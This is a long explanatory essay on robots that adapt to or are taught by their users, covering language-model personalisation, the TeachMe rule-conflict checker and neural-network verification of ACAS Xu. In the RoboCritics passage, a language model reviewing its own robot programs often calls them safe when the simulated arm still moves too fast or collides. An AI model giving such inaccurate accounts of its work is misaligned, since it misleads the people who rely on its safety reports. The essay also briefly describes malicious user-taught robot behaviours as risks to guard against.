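The order of the phases is a problem for robots that learn. If people decide early on whether a robot is easy and pleasant to use, they may stop using one that needs weeks of corrections before it becomes helpful. An adaptive robot therefore needs good default behaviour, which designers have to work out in advance, just as they would for a fixed robot.

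A robot can be worth buying even if it does only one job and does it the same way for everyone. Robot vacuum cleaners have sold in the millions while performing a single household job. Most people want much the same thing from a vacuum cleaner, so it has less need to adapt to each owner, and owners can do some of the adapting themselves by moving cables and chairs out of the way. However, sales don't show whether owners keep using them. In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households and made 149 visits over six months, because researchers knew so little about what happens once the novelty has gone.

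Some people may also prefer a robot that does the same thing every time. None of these trials measured that preference directly, but it fits De Graaf and colleagues' finding that ease of use matters early on. Ruth forgets things, but she may learn what an announcement means if she hears the same one every day. If the robot tried a joke on Monday, a song on Tuesday and a light on Wednesday, it might learn which she liked best but make it harder for her to learn what any of them meant.

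### Personalisation by language models

The tutors described above could choose only from material their designers had written. A large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text, can generate new responses for each user. *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* (Doğan, Markelius and Gunes, 2026) lists existing uses in wellbeing coaching, special education and companionship for older adults. It explains that earlier adaptive robots worked in narrow domains with a limited range of behaviours, and that designers knew whose data had shaped the system. Language models greatly expand that range and give designers less control over it.

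They also describe how such a robot could misread a person. A model trained mostly on the behaviour of neurotypical people might interpret an autistic user's gaze as discomfort and withdraw. It could then explain, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." The explanation sounds considerate, which might discourage the user from objecting. By contrast, the robot in Scassellati and colleagues' study responded to the child's past performance. Scores can also mislead, but they require much less interpretation than a glance.

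Doğan and colleagues would keep personalisation, but they recommend starting with what suits a broad group of similar users and refining it as more information arrives, partly because training a separate model for each person may be impractical. This would also help in the early period, when a new user might give up. But what suits a group can be wrong for one of its members, and a default for "older adults" might not suit someone like Ruth, in ways she couldn't easily correct.

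A robot can ask its user to approve what it learns. In *Incremental learning of humanoid robot behavior from natural interaction*, a person gives a humanoid robot an instruction in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into a series of calls to the robot's existing functions. If the result is wrong, the person explains how to improve it. Once satisfied, the person can tell the robot to remember the corrected behaviour. Confirmation like this would catch many misunderstandings, although Tom would have confirmed the instruction that spoiled his mother's food.

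Few controlled studies have yet tested whether language models make robots more useful. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, a review, suggests future trials comparing robots run by language models with traditional command-based robots. A good trial would need at least three groups: a robot with a fixed script, a robot that chooses among prepared responses for each user, and a robot that generates its own responses. Without the second group, researchers could mistake the benefit of simple personalisation for the benefit of a language model.

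### The proposal that robots should learn with their partners

The strongest recent case for adaptation is *Redefining Robot Generalization Through Interactive Intelligence* (Dey, 2025), which discusses devices that people wear, such as powered artificial legs. Many of these use a finite-state machine, which switches between a few modes, such as standing, walking and climbing stairs, when a sensor reading crosses a fixed threshold. This design is simple and easy to interpret. But the device reacts only after a reading crosses the threshold, the thresholds are usually much the same for everyone, and the device doesn't store the user's long-term preferences.

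The first two premises are most convincing here. People's bodies and gaits vary, and tiredness can change one person's gait within an hour. Dey proposes that the leg should predict what its wearer is about to do, ask, for example, whether the stiffness is comfortable, and remember that the wearer likes a softer ankle on grass. Dey's position paper reports no trial of such a leg.

Dey, Riener and Dosen extended the proposal to robots in general in a 2026 Viewpoint article in *Science Robotics*. They object to treating the robot as a solitary agent and want its underlying model to learn with people and other robots. Their design has six "pillars": prior expectations about interaction, a model of each partner's mind, skills that the robot can recombine, adaptation to social norms, a memory that takes trust into account, and communication. Dey said in a *Nautilus* interview, *How to Build a Trustworthy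 Robot*, that trust would come from a history of successes, failures and the user's preferences.

Nautilus illustrates the idea with Paro, a robot seal used with dementia patients. A future Paro might learn that Sally, who is 96, resists reminders unless they follow a favourite song. This would probably make the robot more useful to her, but it would also make the reminder depend on the song. If Sally stops asking for the song, a robot that always waits for it will never remind her. The designers could prevent this by requiring a reminder within, say, half an hour of the due time, whatever the robot has learned, and letting it adapt within that half hour.

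Dey considers balancing adaptation against safety constraints one of the biggest design challenges. She says that when a robot learns by interacting with its environment, its makers cannot control which experiences it learns from. Her 2025 paper proposes a "low-level reflex layer", like the reflexes of the spinal cord, to block unsafe outputs to the motors. In the interview, she says people should also supervise what the robot learns and start it on controlled experiences before giving it more freedom. She expects human oversight to reduce problems such as learned bias, but not eliminate them.

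The reflex layer is a kind of runtime monitor, so it could stop an artificial knee from bending with dangerous force but would not detect a missed reminder. Supervision could catch the missed reminder if somebody looked for it, but Dey does not say in the interview who would. This matters because a clinic may have staff who can review what a device has learned, while Ruth would have to rely on Tom, who is asleep.

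### How much adaptation the measured gains needed

The first premise holds well for teaching and for devices attached to the body, but poorly for cleaning a floor. The second is plausible wherever skills or health change. For example, a child who improves over a month of practice will need harder activities by the end. De Graaf and colleagues' study of robots in homes supports the fourth, provided that "fit" means doing something people need. The best evidence for the fifth comes from comparing personalised lessons with random ones.

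The third premise, that designers cannot list every need in advance, seems true of homes. The Hertfordshire researchers kept adding and removing behaviours even in a house they had equipped themselves. But the controlled experiments that favour adaptation used nonograms and word reading, which require a limited set of skills that designers could list almost completely. The measured gains therefore show the value of matching prepared material to different people, but provide little evidence about robots that have to meet a need nobody foresaw, where open-ended learning would be most valuable.

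| Robot | What changes with the user | What designers prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle tutor (Leyzberg and colleagues) | The order of lessons | The lessons and the methods of assessing skill |
| Sociable maths tutor (Kennedy and colleagues) | The mix of practice problems, the timing of reminders, the use of a name | The lessons, phrases, gestures and rule for sharing out practice |
| Home robot for autistic children (Scassellati and colleagues) | The difficulty of activities | The activities |
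| Tutor that weighs mastery and engagement (Ramachandran and colleagues) | The form of help | The possible forms of help and the model for choosing among them |
| Humanoid that remembers corrections (*Incremental learning of humanoid robot behavior from natural interaction*) | The sequence of actions and the stored corrections | The functions from which it builds the sequence |

Some of this adaptation has few enough possible outcomes to check completely. Kennedy and colleagues' robot gave each child 24 division problems, with at least three for each of four divisors, and allocated the other 12 according to the child's mistakes. There are only 455 ways to divide 12 problems among four divisors, so a program could check every allocation almost instantly. A language model that calls functions is much harder to check completely. With ten functions, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five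 calls, even before counting the objects and places each call might involve.

Ruth's fridge alert may need no more than the tutors did. If the maker offered five wordings, four volumes, three rooms in which to speak and an optional flashing light, the robot would have 120 versions of the alert. Dixon and colleagues' fridge check took 12.3 seconds, so a model checker could check all 120 in about 25 minutes if the model stayed roughly the same size. The robot could then learn which version gets Ruth out of her chair, and the maker would already have checked that version. This would not help if Ruth wanted something the maker had not included, such as a reminder about her tablets when she opens the fridge at night. She would then need to add her own rules, which the Care-O-bot's TeachMe system allows.

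## A care robot that users can teach, with each new rule checked

If Ruth wants the robot to ask about her tablets whenever she opens the fridge at night, she or Tom can add that rule with TeachMe, a laptop program that writes to the Care-O-bot's rule database. *Teach Me–Show Me* (Saunders, Syrdal and colleagues, 2016) describes TeachMe and a trial with 20 people, none of whom programmed computers. Adding a rule changes the robot's program, so the earlier proofs about its 31 default behaviours no longer cover it. Koay, Webster and colleagues therefore added an automatic check that compares each new rule with the existing ones before the robot follows it (*Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, 2021).

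### Teaching the robot what to do and when

The user first chooses what the robot should do. To get a warning about the kettle, for example, the user selects a move to the kitchen entrance and presses a button labelled "learn it", then types "The kettle is on, are you making tea?" and presses the button again. The user then chooses when the robot should do this, using a list that includes events in the house, the location of the person or the robot, and diary times. TeachMe displays the whole rule for review, and the user presses "make me do this from now on" to add it to the database.

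TeachMe also fills in details that most people would forget. Suppose Tom asks for a medicine reminder at five o'clock. If the rule checked only that it was past five, its condition would stay true all evening and the robot would keep repeating the reminder. TeachMe adds a memory entry that records whether the robot has given the reminder, and a second rule that clears the entry after midnight. Without the second rule, Ruth would hear the reminder only on the first day. These templates make TeachMe less general than ordinary programming. It also gives every taught rule the same priority, whereas engineers can set priorities through a separate interface.

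Many systems for teaching robots use machine learning to derive a policy from demonstrations. Koay and colleagues explain that TeachMe instead uses explicit rules so that non-programmers can read, understand and change them. A companion program, Show Me, learns from data but also produces readable rules. The user names an activity, such as "preparing food", and carries it out while the program records the house's sensors. An algorithm called C5.0 turns the recording into if-then rules. When these rules put the probability that someone is preparing food above 50%, the label "preparing food" becomes true. The user can then use that label in TeachMe. The evaluation of Show Me was very preliminary, with only three participants.

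In the TeachMe trial, participants chose three rules of increasing difficulty, taught them to the robot and tested them. One of the hardest made the robot come to the table and give a warning if the microwave had been open or running for more than a minute, then repeat the warning every minute until somebody dealt with the microwave. Participants gave TeachMe a mean score of 79.75 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100, on which 68 is about average. All 20 thought they could teach the robot and said they would do so for a relative or someone in their care.

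An experimenter stayed with the participants and helped when asked, so the trial does not show how well they would manage alone. Older participants gave lower ratings. Saunders and colleagues concluded that TeachMe may suit carers and relatives better than elderly people. Since Ruth can't read a small screen, Tom would probably have to write her rules.

### How one rule can block another

A new rule can stop an old one from running, or never run itself, even if each seems sensible alone. To detect this, Koay and colleagues write a behaviour b as

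b: IF p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ THEN A

where the p's are preconditions, all of which must hold, and A is a sequence of actions. They use P(b) for the set of preconditions and π(b) for the priority. The symbol ⊆ means that the second set includes everything in the first. They define four relations between a pair of behaviours:

| Relation | Preconditions | Priorities | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ overrides b₂ | P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) | π(b₁) > π(b₂) | b₂ never runs |
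| b₁ interferes with b₂ | P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) | π(b₁) = π(b₂) | Whenever b₂ could run, b₁ might run instead |
| b₁ potentially overrides b₂ | P(b₂) ⊆ P(b₁) | π(b₁) > π(b₂) | b₁ takes precedence over b₂ if its extra preconditions also hold |
| b₁ potentially interferes with b₂ | P(b₂) ⊆ P(b₁) | π(b₁) = π(b₂) | Either might run if b₁'s extra preconditions also hold |

A rule with fewer preconditions applies in more situations. If P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂), then b₁ is ready to run whenever b₂ is.

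Koay and colleagues illustrate this with two rules about the fridge. Rule B24, with priority 30, sends the robot to the kitchen if the fridge is open. A user then adds B37, with priority 10. If the fridge is open and the sofa is occupied, B37 sends the robot to the sofa to announce that the fridge is open. B24's only condition is also a condition of B37, so whenever B37 is ready, B24 is ready too and has the higher priority. B24 therefore always overrides B37, and the robot goes to the kitchen instead of telling the person on the sofa.

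If both rules have priority 10, B24 interferes with B37. Only B24 is ready when the sofa is empty, but when somebody is on it, the two rules tie and the robot could run either. The new rule, B37, might therefore work on some days or never work at all. B37 also potentially interferes with B24, because potential interference is the same relationship described from the other rule's side.

Suppose an engineer gives B37 the higher priority. The robot will go to the sofa if somebody is there and to the kitchen otherwise, which is probably what the user wanted. But B37 can now override B24, so the checker still reports a conflict. Some of its warnings will thus be about reasonable exceptions to a general rule. TeachMe users cannot create this exception by changing priorities. When the checker finds a conflict, they can only amend a rule, delete one or ignore the warning.

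### Why TeachMe does not run a model checker

The checker can search the robot's database in less than a second. It compares a new rule only once with each existing rule, so doubling the number of rules roughly doubles the work, and it avoids the state explosion that occurs in model checking.

Koay and colleagues decided against model checking mainly because they did not know how to explain its output to ordinary users. A counterexample is a sequence of states that the user has to interpret, whereas a warning about two rules can show both rules and their shared preconditions on one screen. Koay's co-authors included Webster, Dixon and Gainer, who had already built tools for model checking this robot. Speed was a lesser concern, since CRutoN could regenerate the model after each new rule and Dixon and colleagues' seven checks had taken 65 seconds altogether.

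For the fridge alert, Tom might have to read the run in which somebody shuts the fridge while the robot answers the doorbell, and work out that nothing went wrong.

A model checker also needs specifications, and users do not write any when they teach a rule. Koay and colleagues suggest some general ones for a future version, such as whether a new rule's preconditions can ever hold and whether the rule can then run. The maker could also have its own list of properties rechecked after each addition, with a plain sentence prepared for each possible failure, such as "With this rule, the robot may not finish the fridge alert." The user would not see the details of the counterexample but would know which guarantee no longer held. If new rules did not enlarge the model much, the recheck might take a minute or two.

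### How 20 people responded to the warnings

To test the checker, Koay and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 26 to 69, eight of whom had programmed robots. Each played a newly hired technician, complete with white coat, who had to set up the Care-O-bot for a fictitious older woman called Ethel. The instructions amounted to four tasks:

1. If the kettle or microwave is on, or the fridge is open, go to the kitchen entrance and raise the tray.
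2. If Ethel is sitting on the sofa, go to the sofa.
3. If the kettle is on, ask "Are you making tea?" and go to the sofa.
4. If the fridge is open, say "The fridge door is open."

The third task conflicts with the first because the kettle would send the robot to two places. The fourth also conflicts with the first. The robot could both announce the open fridge and go to the kitchen, but it would choose one rule and might never carry out the other.

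Half the participants had the checker on for the first three tasks and off for the fourth. The other half had it the other way round. Even with the checker off, participants could find a problem by trying the rule on the real robot. After each part, they filled in the usability survey and answered two more questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | With checker | Without checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
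| General usability, out of 100 | 80.12 | 78.38 | No significant difference |
| Helped me resolve inconsistencies in the instructions, out of 5 | 4.0 | 3.3 | p < 0.01, r = 0.60 |
| Helped me understand how behaviours can interfere, out of 5 | 4.45 | 3.8 | p < 0.05, r = 0.57 |

p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the checker had no effect, and r measures the size of the effect. Koay and colleagues describe both effects as moderate. Usability scores did not differ significantly, but their spread implies a 95% confidence interval for the checker's effect from a loss of about one point to a gain of about five, so the checker probably did not make TeachMe much harder to use.

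The other two scores rose on average, but on each question at least half the participants gave the checker no higher a score. The questions measured whether people felt helped, not whether they fixed the conflict correctly. Koay and colleagues found no significant effect of gender or technical background, but they acknowledge that the sample was small and unbalanced and that each person took part only once. With eight robot programmers and twelve other participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the two groups.

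Both conflicts were also as simple as possible, since the clashing rules had the same single precondition. The study does not show whether people could deal with conflicts between rules whose preconditions only partly overlap, or whether they would notice a conflict that the checker had missed.

### Conflicts and harms that the check misses

Suppose Tom teaches the robot to go to the kitchen if the fridge is open and it is evening, and Ruth teaches it to come to the sofa if the fridge is open and someone is sitting there. The sets are {fridge open, evening} and {fridge open, sofa occupied}. Neither contains the other, so the checker gives no warning. At eight in the evening, with Ruth on the sofa and the fridge open, both rules are ready and the robot could go to either place.

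Ethel's instructions contain a conflict of this kind. The first task sends the robot to the kitchen if the fridge is open, and the second sends it to the sofa if she is sitting there. If she leaves the fridge open and sits on the sofa, both apply. Koay and colleagues describe interference only in the third and fourth tasks, and their definitions do not cover the conflict between the first two because {fridge open} and {sofa occupied} have nothing in common.

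The checker could instead test whether two sets of preconditions can ever be true together. This would catch both examples, but it would produce far too many warnings, because the original 31 behaviours form 465 pairs and most events in a house can happen at the same time. A useful check would also have to compare the actions, since a robot can say two things in succession but cannot go to two rooms at once.

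Some rules conflict even though their preconditions are never met at the same time. Suppose Ruth teaches the robot to go from the living room to the kitchen when the television is on, because the robot blocks her view. Tom, who wants her to have company, teaches it to go from the kitchen to the living room when the television is on. The robot will shuttle between the rooms until someone turns the television off. The pairwise check would miss this loop because it examines only preconditions, but a model checker could find it by following the effects of each action.

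Interactions can also involve more than two rules. *SHACR* (2026), a paper on smart-home automation, describes how three rules, one of which runs a robot vacuum cleaner daily, together leave a flat unsecured. Each rule is correct on its own, but the three interact through a shared sensor to cause the failure.

The checker also compares conditions only by name, so it cannot detect that the hour between ten and eleven falls in the morning, or that a robot near the sofa is in the living room. A label learned by Show Me could cause the same problem, because the checker would treat "preparing food" and "microwave on" as unrelated even if one usually implies the other.

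The checker handles only conditions joined by "and". To allow "or" and "not", Koay and colleagues propose replacing each set of preconditions with a logical formula F(b). The checker would then test whether F(b₂) → F(b₁) is always true, instead of whether P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂). A standard program called a SAT solver could do this. With this change alone, however, the checker would not find Tom and Ruth's overlapping fridge rules, since neither formula implies the other.

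TeachMe's check can detect some conflicts between rules, but a harmful rule may not conflict with any other. For example, users can ask for a medicine reminder every four hours. If Ruth should take her tablets once a day, this rule could lead her to take several doses, yet the check would accept it because it has no specification of what is safe for her. For the check to reject the rule, the maker or a carer would have to specify how often the robot may remind her about each medicine.

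### Who should be allowed to teach the robot

TeachMe lets a user type any sentence for the robot to speak. Someone could make it announce every evening, "You have already taken your tablets." Ruth might well believe it, and the checker would find no conflict. Saunders and colleagues also suggest connecting the robot to a text-messaging service to alert a carer if a person had been in bed for more than 12 hours with no activity in the kitchen. A controlling relative could use the same sensors to get a message whenever Ruth got up.

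Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, describes how attackers could exploit the customisation of a robot's behaviour without altering its hardware or original software. In one hypothetical example, a nurse teaches a care-home robot to lift patients in a way that hurts them, and the learning system cannot tell that the demonstration is malicious. TeachMe limits this risk because users can combine existing actions but cannot teach new movements. In another example, a woman in Kansas tells a driverless car to take her blind father to Manhattan, meaning the nearby town, and it takes him to New York.

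Colledanchise expects accidents to be more common than attacks, because robots will have more inexperienced or careless users than malicious ones. This seems likely. Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang (2021), in *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming*, cite earlier research which found that software written by ordinary users contains extensive errors and that novices tend to value speed and ease over robustness.

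One proposed defence is to rank protective behaviours above anything the user teaches. A robot might stop when it overheats and recharge when its battery is low, whatever task it has been given. This works only if those behaviours can interrupt the user's task. Colledanchise also recommends readable behaviours, automatic analysis of new behaviours, and runtime monitors.

More controversially, Colledanchise would also hide the protective behaviours from users. This could make it harder for an attacker to find a way round them. But it conflicts with the aims of TeachMe, since a user can't understand a warning about a hidden rule. All 20 participants in Saunders and colleagues' trial said it was useful to know what the robot could already do. Makers could let users read the protective rules but not change them.

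Honest users can also disagree about what the robot should do. In Koay and colleagues' study, one person wrote the instructions, another taught the robot, and a third, Ethel, would have had to live with it. If Ruth's rule interferes with Tom's and the two have equal priority, the outcome depends on the order in which a database returns them. A maker could instead let Ruth change announcements, let Tom add reminders and require a nurse's approval for anything about medicine. That would be safer but would reduce the flexibility that TeachMe was meant to provide.

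### Later tools with built-in checks

Newer tools can check more than TeachMe does, though the most powerful ones still require technical knowledge. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents software for robots that use behaviour trees. An engineer writes the tree and its specifications in a formal language, and the software passes them to a model checker. It can also generate the program that the robot runs, which reduces the risk that this program differs from what was checked. Ruth and Tom could not write those specifications, but software like this could work behind a simpler interface.

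Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) designed *VeriPlan* to give ordinary users access to a model checker. The user describes a task in plain English, and a language model proposes a plan. The language model also extracts the user's rules, converts them into temporal logic and translates them back into English for approval. The model checker then tests the plan against the approved rules. If the plan breaks any, the checker reports them and the language model tries again, up to three attempts in total. This avoids the problem that worried Koay and colleagues, because users see which of their own rules failed instead of having to interpret a counterexample.

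But the proof is useful only if the user's rule has been translated correctly. VeriPlan's published examples include the rule that someone must collect children from school at four o'clock on weekdays. The formula uses an operator that means "at some point in the future", so collecting them at nine in the evening would satisfy that part of it. If the English version of the formula repeats the user's words, the user will approve it without noticing that the formula omits the deadline.

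Users can also set how strictly VeriPlan enforces each rule. A plan may break a less strict rule as long as VeriPlan reports the violation to the user, and the model checker is less likely to include such a rule in a given test. Loose enforcement is reasonable for a preference about dinner but dangerous for a limit on medicine. The 12 participants, whose average age was 25, rated the language model's plans and the system's usability more highly with these features than without them. They planned cooking, weekly schedules and the movement of patients, and no robot carried out the plans.

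*Distill* (2026) explains that most tools for ordinary users work with actions such as "move to the kitchen" and leave out the movements needed to perform them. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks those movements. A language model writes a program for a robot arm, the program runs in simulation, and five "critics" look for collisions, excessive speed, dangerous gripper movements, wasted space and places where the arm could trap a hand. The user can press a button to send a problem back to the language model for correction.

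Kim and colleagues gave 18 people three tasks and let half of them use the critics. Scores out of ten were significantly higher with critics on the first two tasks (6.78 against 5.56, and 6.67 against 5.44). They were also higher on the third (5.56 against 3.89), but not significantly. The same five critics calculated the scores, so participants with access to them could correct the faults that would lose them points. Robotics experts had not validated the critics' judgements, and a critic checks only the simulated run, which does not cover every situation the program might encounter.

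Kim and colleagues also compared the critics with a language model that had the same safety rules in its instructions and reviewed its own programs. Across three tasks, the programs scored 6.3 on average with self-review and 7.7 with external critics. The language model often described its program as safe when the simulated arm still moved too fast or hit something. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so newer models might do better. Neither method reliably removed the places where the arm could trap a hand, partly because the available commands gave the language model few other ways to move the arm.

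Some participants found the automatic corrections too cautious, because avoiding an object could prevent the robot from completing its task. Others relied on them heavily. One admitted to being "kind of lazy" and pressing the buttons again whenever a correction failed, without studying the result. TeachMe's users could become similarly careless if they assumed that a rule was safe because no warning appeared.

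## An aircraft collision-avoidance network that was trained, frozen and then verified

TeachMe's checker can compare rules because each rule lists its conditions. A neural network contains only numbers, so it can't be checked this way. But once those numbers stop changing, the network is a fixed mathematical function, and a tool can sometimes prove that a claim holds for every input in a given range. Researchers have tested such tools since 2017 on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision.

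### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The original ACAS Xu logic is a table of scores, calculated in advance, for every action in millions of situations. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
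- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

The full table is hundreds of gigabytes. After the designers thinned it by a factor of 180, it still had 120 million situations with five scores each. That took over 2 GB, too much for the computers already certified for aircraft, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores, which reduced the storage to 2.4 MB. Because one large network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, they replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each takes the other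 five inputs.

The first set of small networks copied the table closely but had about 25% more near mid-air collisions in 10 million simulated encounters. After two changes to the training, the rate fell to 1.45 per 10,000 encounters, about the same as the table's 1.47. Work on compression continues, and *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes replacing the networks with a compact branching structure.

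These networks learned from a table of correct answers, so researchers could check their outputs against it at all 120 million points. Robots that learn by trial and error usually have no such table. But even a network that matches the table at every point could give a wrong answer between points, where real aircraft will nearly always be.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for checking all inputs, including those that testing leaves out. Each hidden neuron in the ACAS Xu networks adds up weighted values from the previous layer, then applies a function called ReLU. If the sum is positive, ReLU keeps it and the neuron is active. If the sum is negative, ReLU replaces it with zero and the neuron is inactive. When the state of every neuron is known, the network becomes a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard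 technique, can determine whether any input that produces those states breaks a property.

300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, which means no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Reluplex lets some of the network's equations be temporarily wrong, repairs them one at a time, and guesses whether a neuron is active only when repeated repairs fail.

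A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Suppose x is how far a robot has drifted from the centre of a corridor, in metres, with negative values to the left. The output y is the size of its steering correction:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

(Katz and colleagues solve the same equations in their own example. They describe the output as identical to the input, which is true of these equations only when x is not negative.)

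Can any x between 0 and 1 produce a y between 0.5 and 1? In simplified form, the search goes like this:

1. Start with every value at 0. y is too small, so raise it to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals a + b, so raise a to 0.5.
3. Now a no longer equals max(0, x), so raise x to 0.5.
4. b = max(0, −0.5) = 0, so every equation holds.

The answer is yes, for example at x = 0.5, and the search never had to guess a neuron's state.

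Now suppose the maker wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.1 when x is between −1 and 1. The tool looks for a violation, an x that makes y greater than 1.1. Since a and b can each be at most 1, their sum can be at most 2, which isn't a tight enough limit. So the tool splits the problem:

- If a is active, x is between 0 and 1. Then b is 0, and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If a is inactive, x is between −1 and 0. Then a is 0, and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

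Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds for every one of the infinitely many values of x. Two neurons have four combinations of states, but two cases were enough because fixing a also fixed b. Katz and colleagues often found the same in the larger ACAS Xu networks, where splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled all the others.

### What Reluplex found

Each of the 45 networks has 300 hidden neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. In their version of the networks, the advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

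| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23.0 |
| 3. For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
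| 4. The same, for a slower intruder straight ahead and moving away | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5. For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. For an intruder far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
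| 9. For a nearby intruder, the advisory is "strong left" even after a previous "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10. For a far-away intruder, with a different previous advisory from property 6, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing in total. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. This discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

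The 35 violations of property 2 were treated differently. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they can give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. That may be right, but if so, the property was a poor specification. A maker who reclassifies failures after seeing them should have to explain why, or the list of properties will shrink to those the networks happen to satisfy.

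### What a proof about the network leaves open

Property 3 concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft flying towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. They will meet in less than a second. Even if the aircraft using the network turned hard immediately, it would move only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof therefore doesn't show that the aircraft will avoid a collision, only that the network will not output "clear of conflict".

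To prove that, a tool has to analyse the aircraft and network together over time, because each advisory changes the situation the network responds to next. Katz and colleagues suggested combining Reluplex with earlier work on the table version, which had looked for situations that could not lead to a collision.

Verifiers can now do a combined analysis for some small systems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes control tasks in which a second network, called a safety certificate, marks out a set of states. The verifier has to show that every state in the set is safe and that a system in the set will still be in it after the next step. If both are true, a system that starts in the set remains safe for as long as it runs. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding violations in the other six.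 The tasks have only two to six state variables, and the proofs apply to the equations that describe the system's motion. In a related quadrotor task, a small neural network replaces those equations, so the proof doesn't cover any difference between that network and the real quadrotor.

Katz and colleagues also tested whether sensor error could change one network's advisory, allowing every input to be wrong by up to a set amount. They tried five starting points. At one of them, an error of 0.05 could change the advisory but an error of 0.025 could not. At another, no error up to 0.1 could change it, but proving this took four hours, compared with six seconds for an error of 0.01. Each result applies only to inputs near the point tested.

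Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu also considers several situations the aircraft might be in, weights each by its likelihood and chooses the advisory with the best combined score. A property proved about the network alone may therefore not hold for the whole system. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, the network scores "clear of conflict" 2, left 1 and right 5. In the second, the scores are 2, 5 and 1. The lowest score is best, so the network would not choose "clear of conflict" in either situation alone. But "clear of conflict" averages 2, while left and right each average 3, so the system would choose it. A proof about the advisory that reaches the aircraft would have to include this averaging step.

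Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A standard program that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order in which it adds them. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

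Rounding still causes problems nine years later. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges could count both as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to stay exactly within the limits and ran every counterexample on the same software. They put results within 0.0001 of the boundary in a separate category. Ladner and colleagues accept that different software could still give a different answer this close to the boundary. Makers can reduce the risk by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

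The verifier can have bugs too. On the ACAS Xu problems, three of the 13 tools in 2026 incurred penalties for wrong answers. A counterexample is easy to confirm, since anyone can run the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check.

### How far verification reaches in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks can now be checked much faster than they could with Reluplex. The competition applies the first four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, making 186 checks. Three tools settled every check, with 139 proofs and 47 violations, within a limit of 116 seconds per check. The full set therefore takes at most six hours, including the five checks on which Reluplex timed out. The machines were also more powerful, so better methods explain only part of the gain. The field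 is also growing, with eight teams in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven a year later.

Networks that process images are harder to verify. On one set of image classifiers with 17 to 19 convolutional layers, the best tool settled 160 of 200 checks. On another set, which the organisers chose for its difficulty, it settled 38 of 60. These checks are also much weaker than the ACAS Xu properties, typically covering only whether tiny changes to one picture can change its label. One problem set for indoor robots includes camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The competition includes a network with 138 million parameters, but some of the checks on it involve changing a single pixel. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to what a tool can prove unless the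 range of inputs is also stated.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may then perform worse. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained to withstand changes of about 3% in the brightness of any pixel. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, these classifiers are right about 57% of the time, whereas ordinary ones are right more than 90% of the time. A tool could prove for only about 35% of the pictures that the classifier would give the correct label under every such change.

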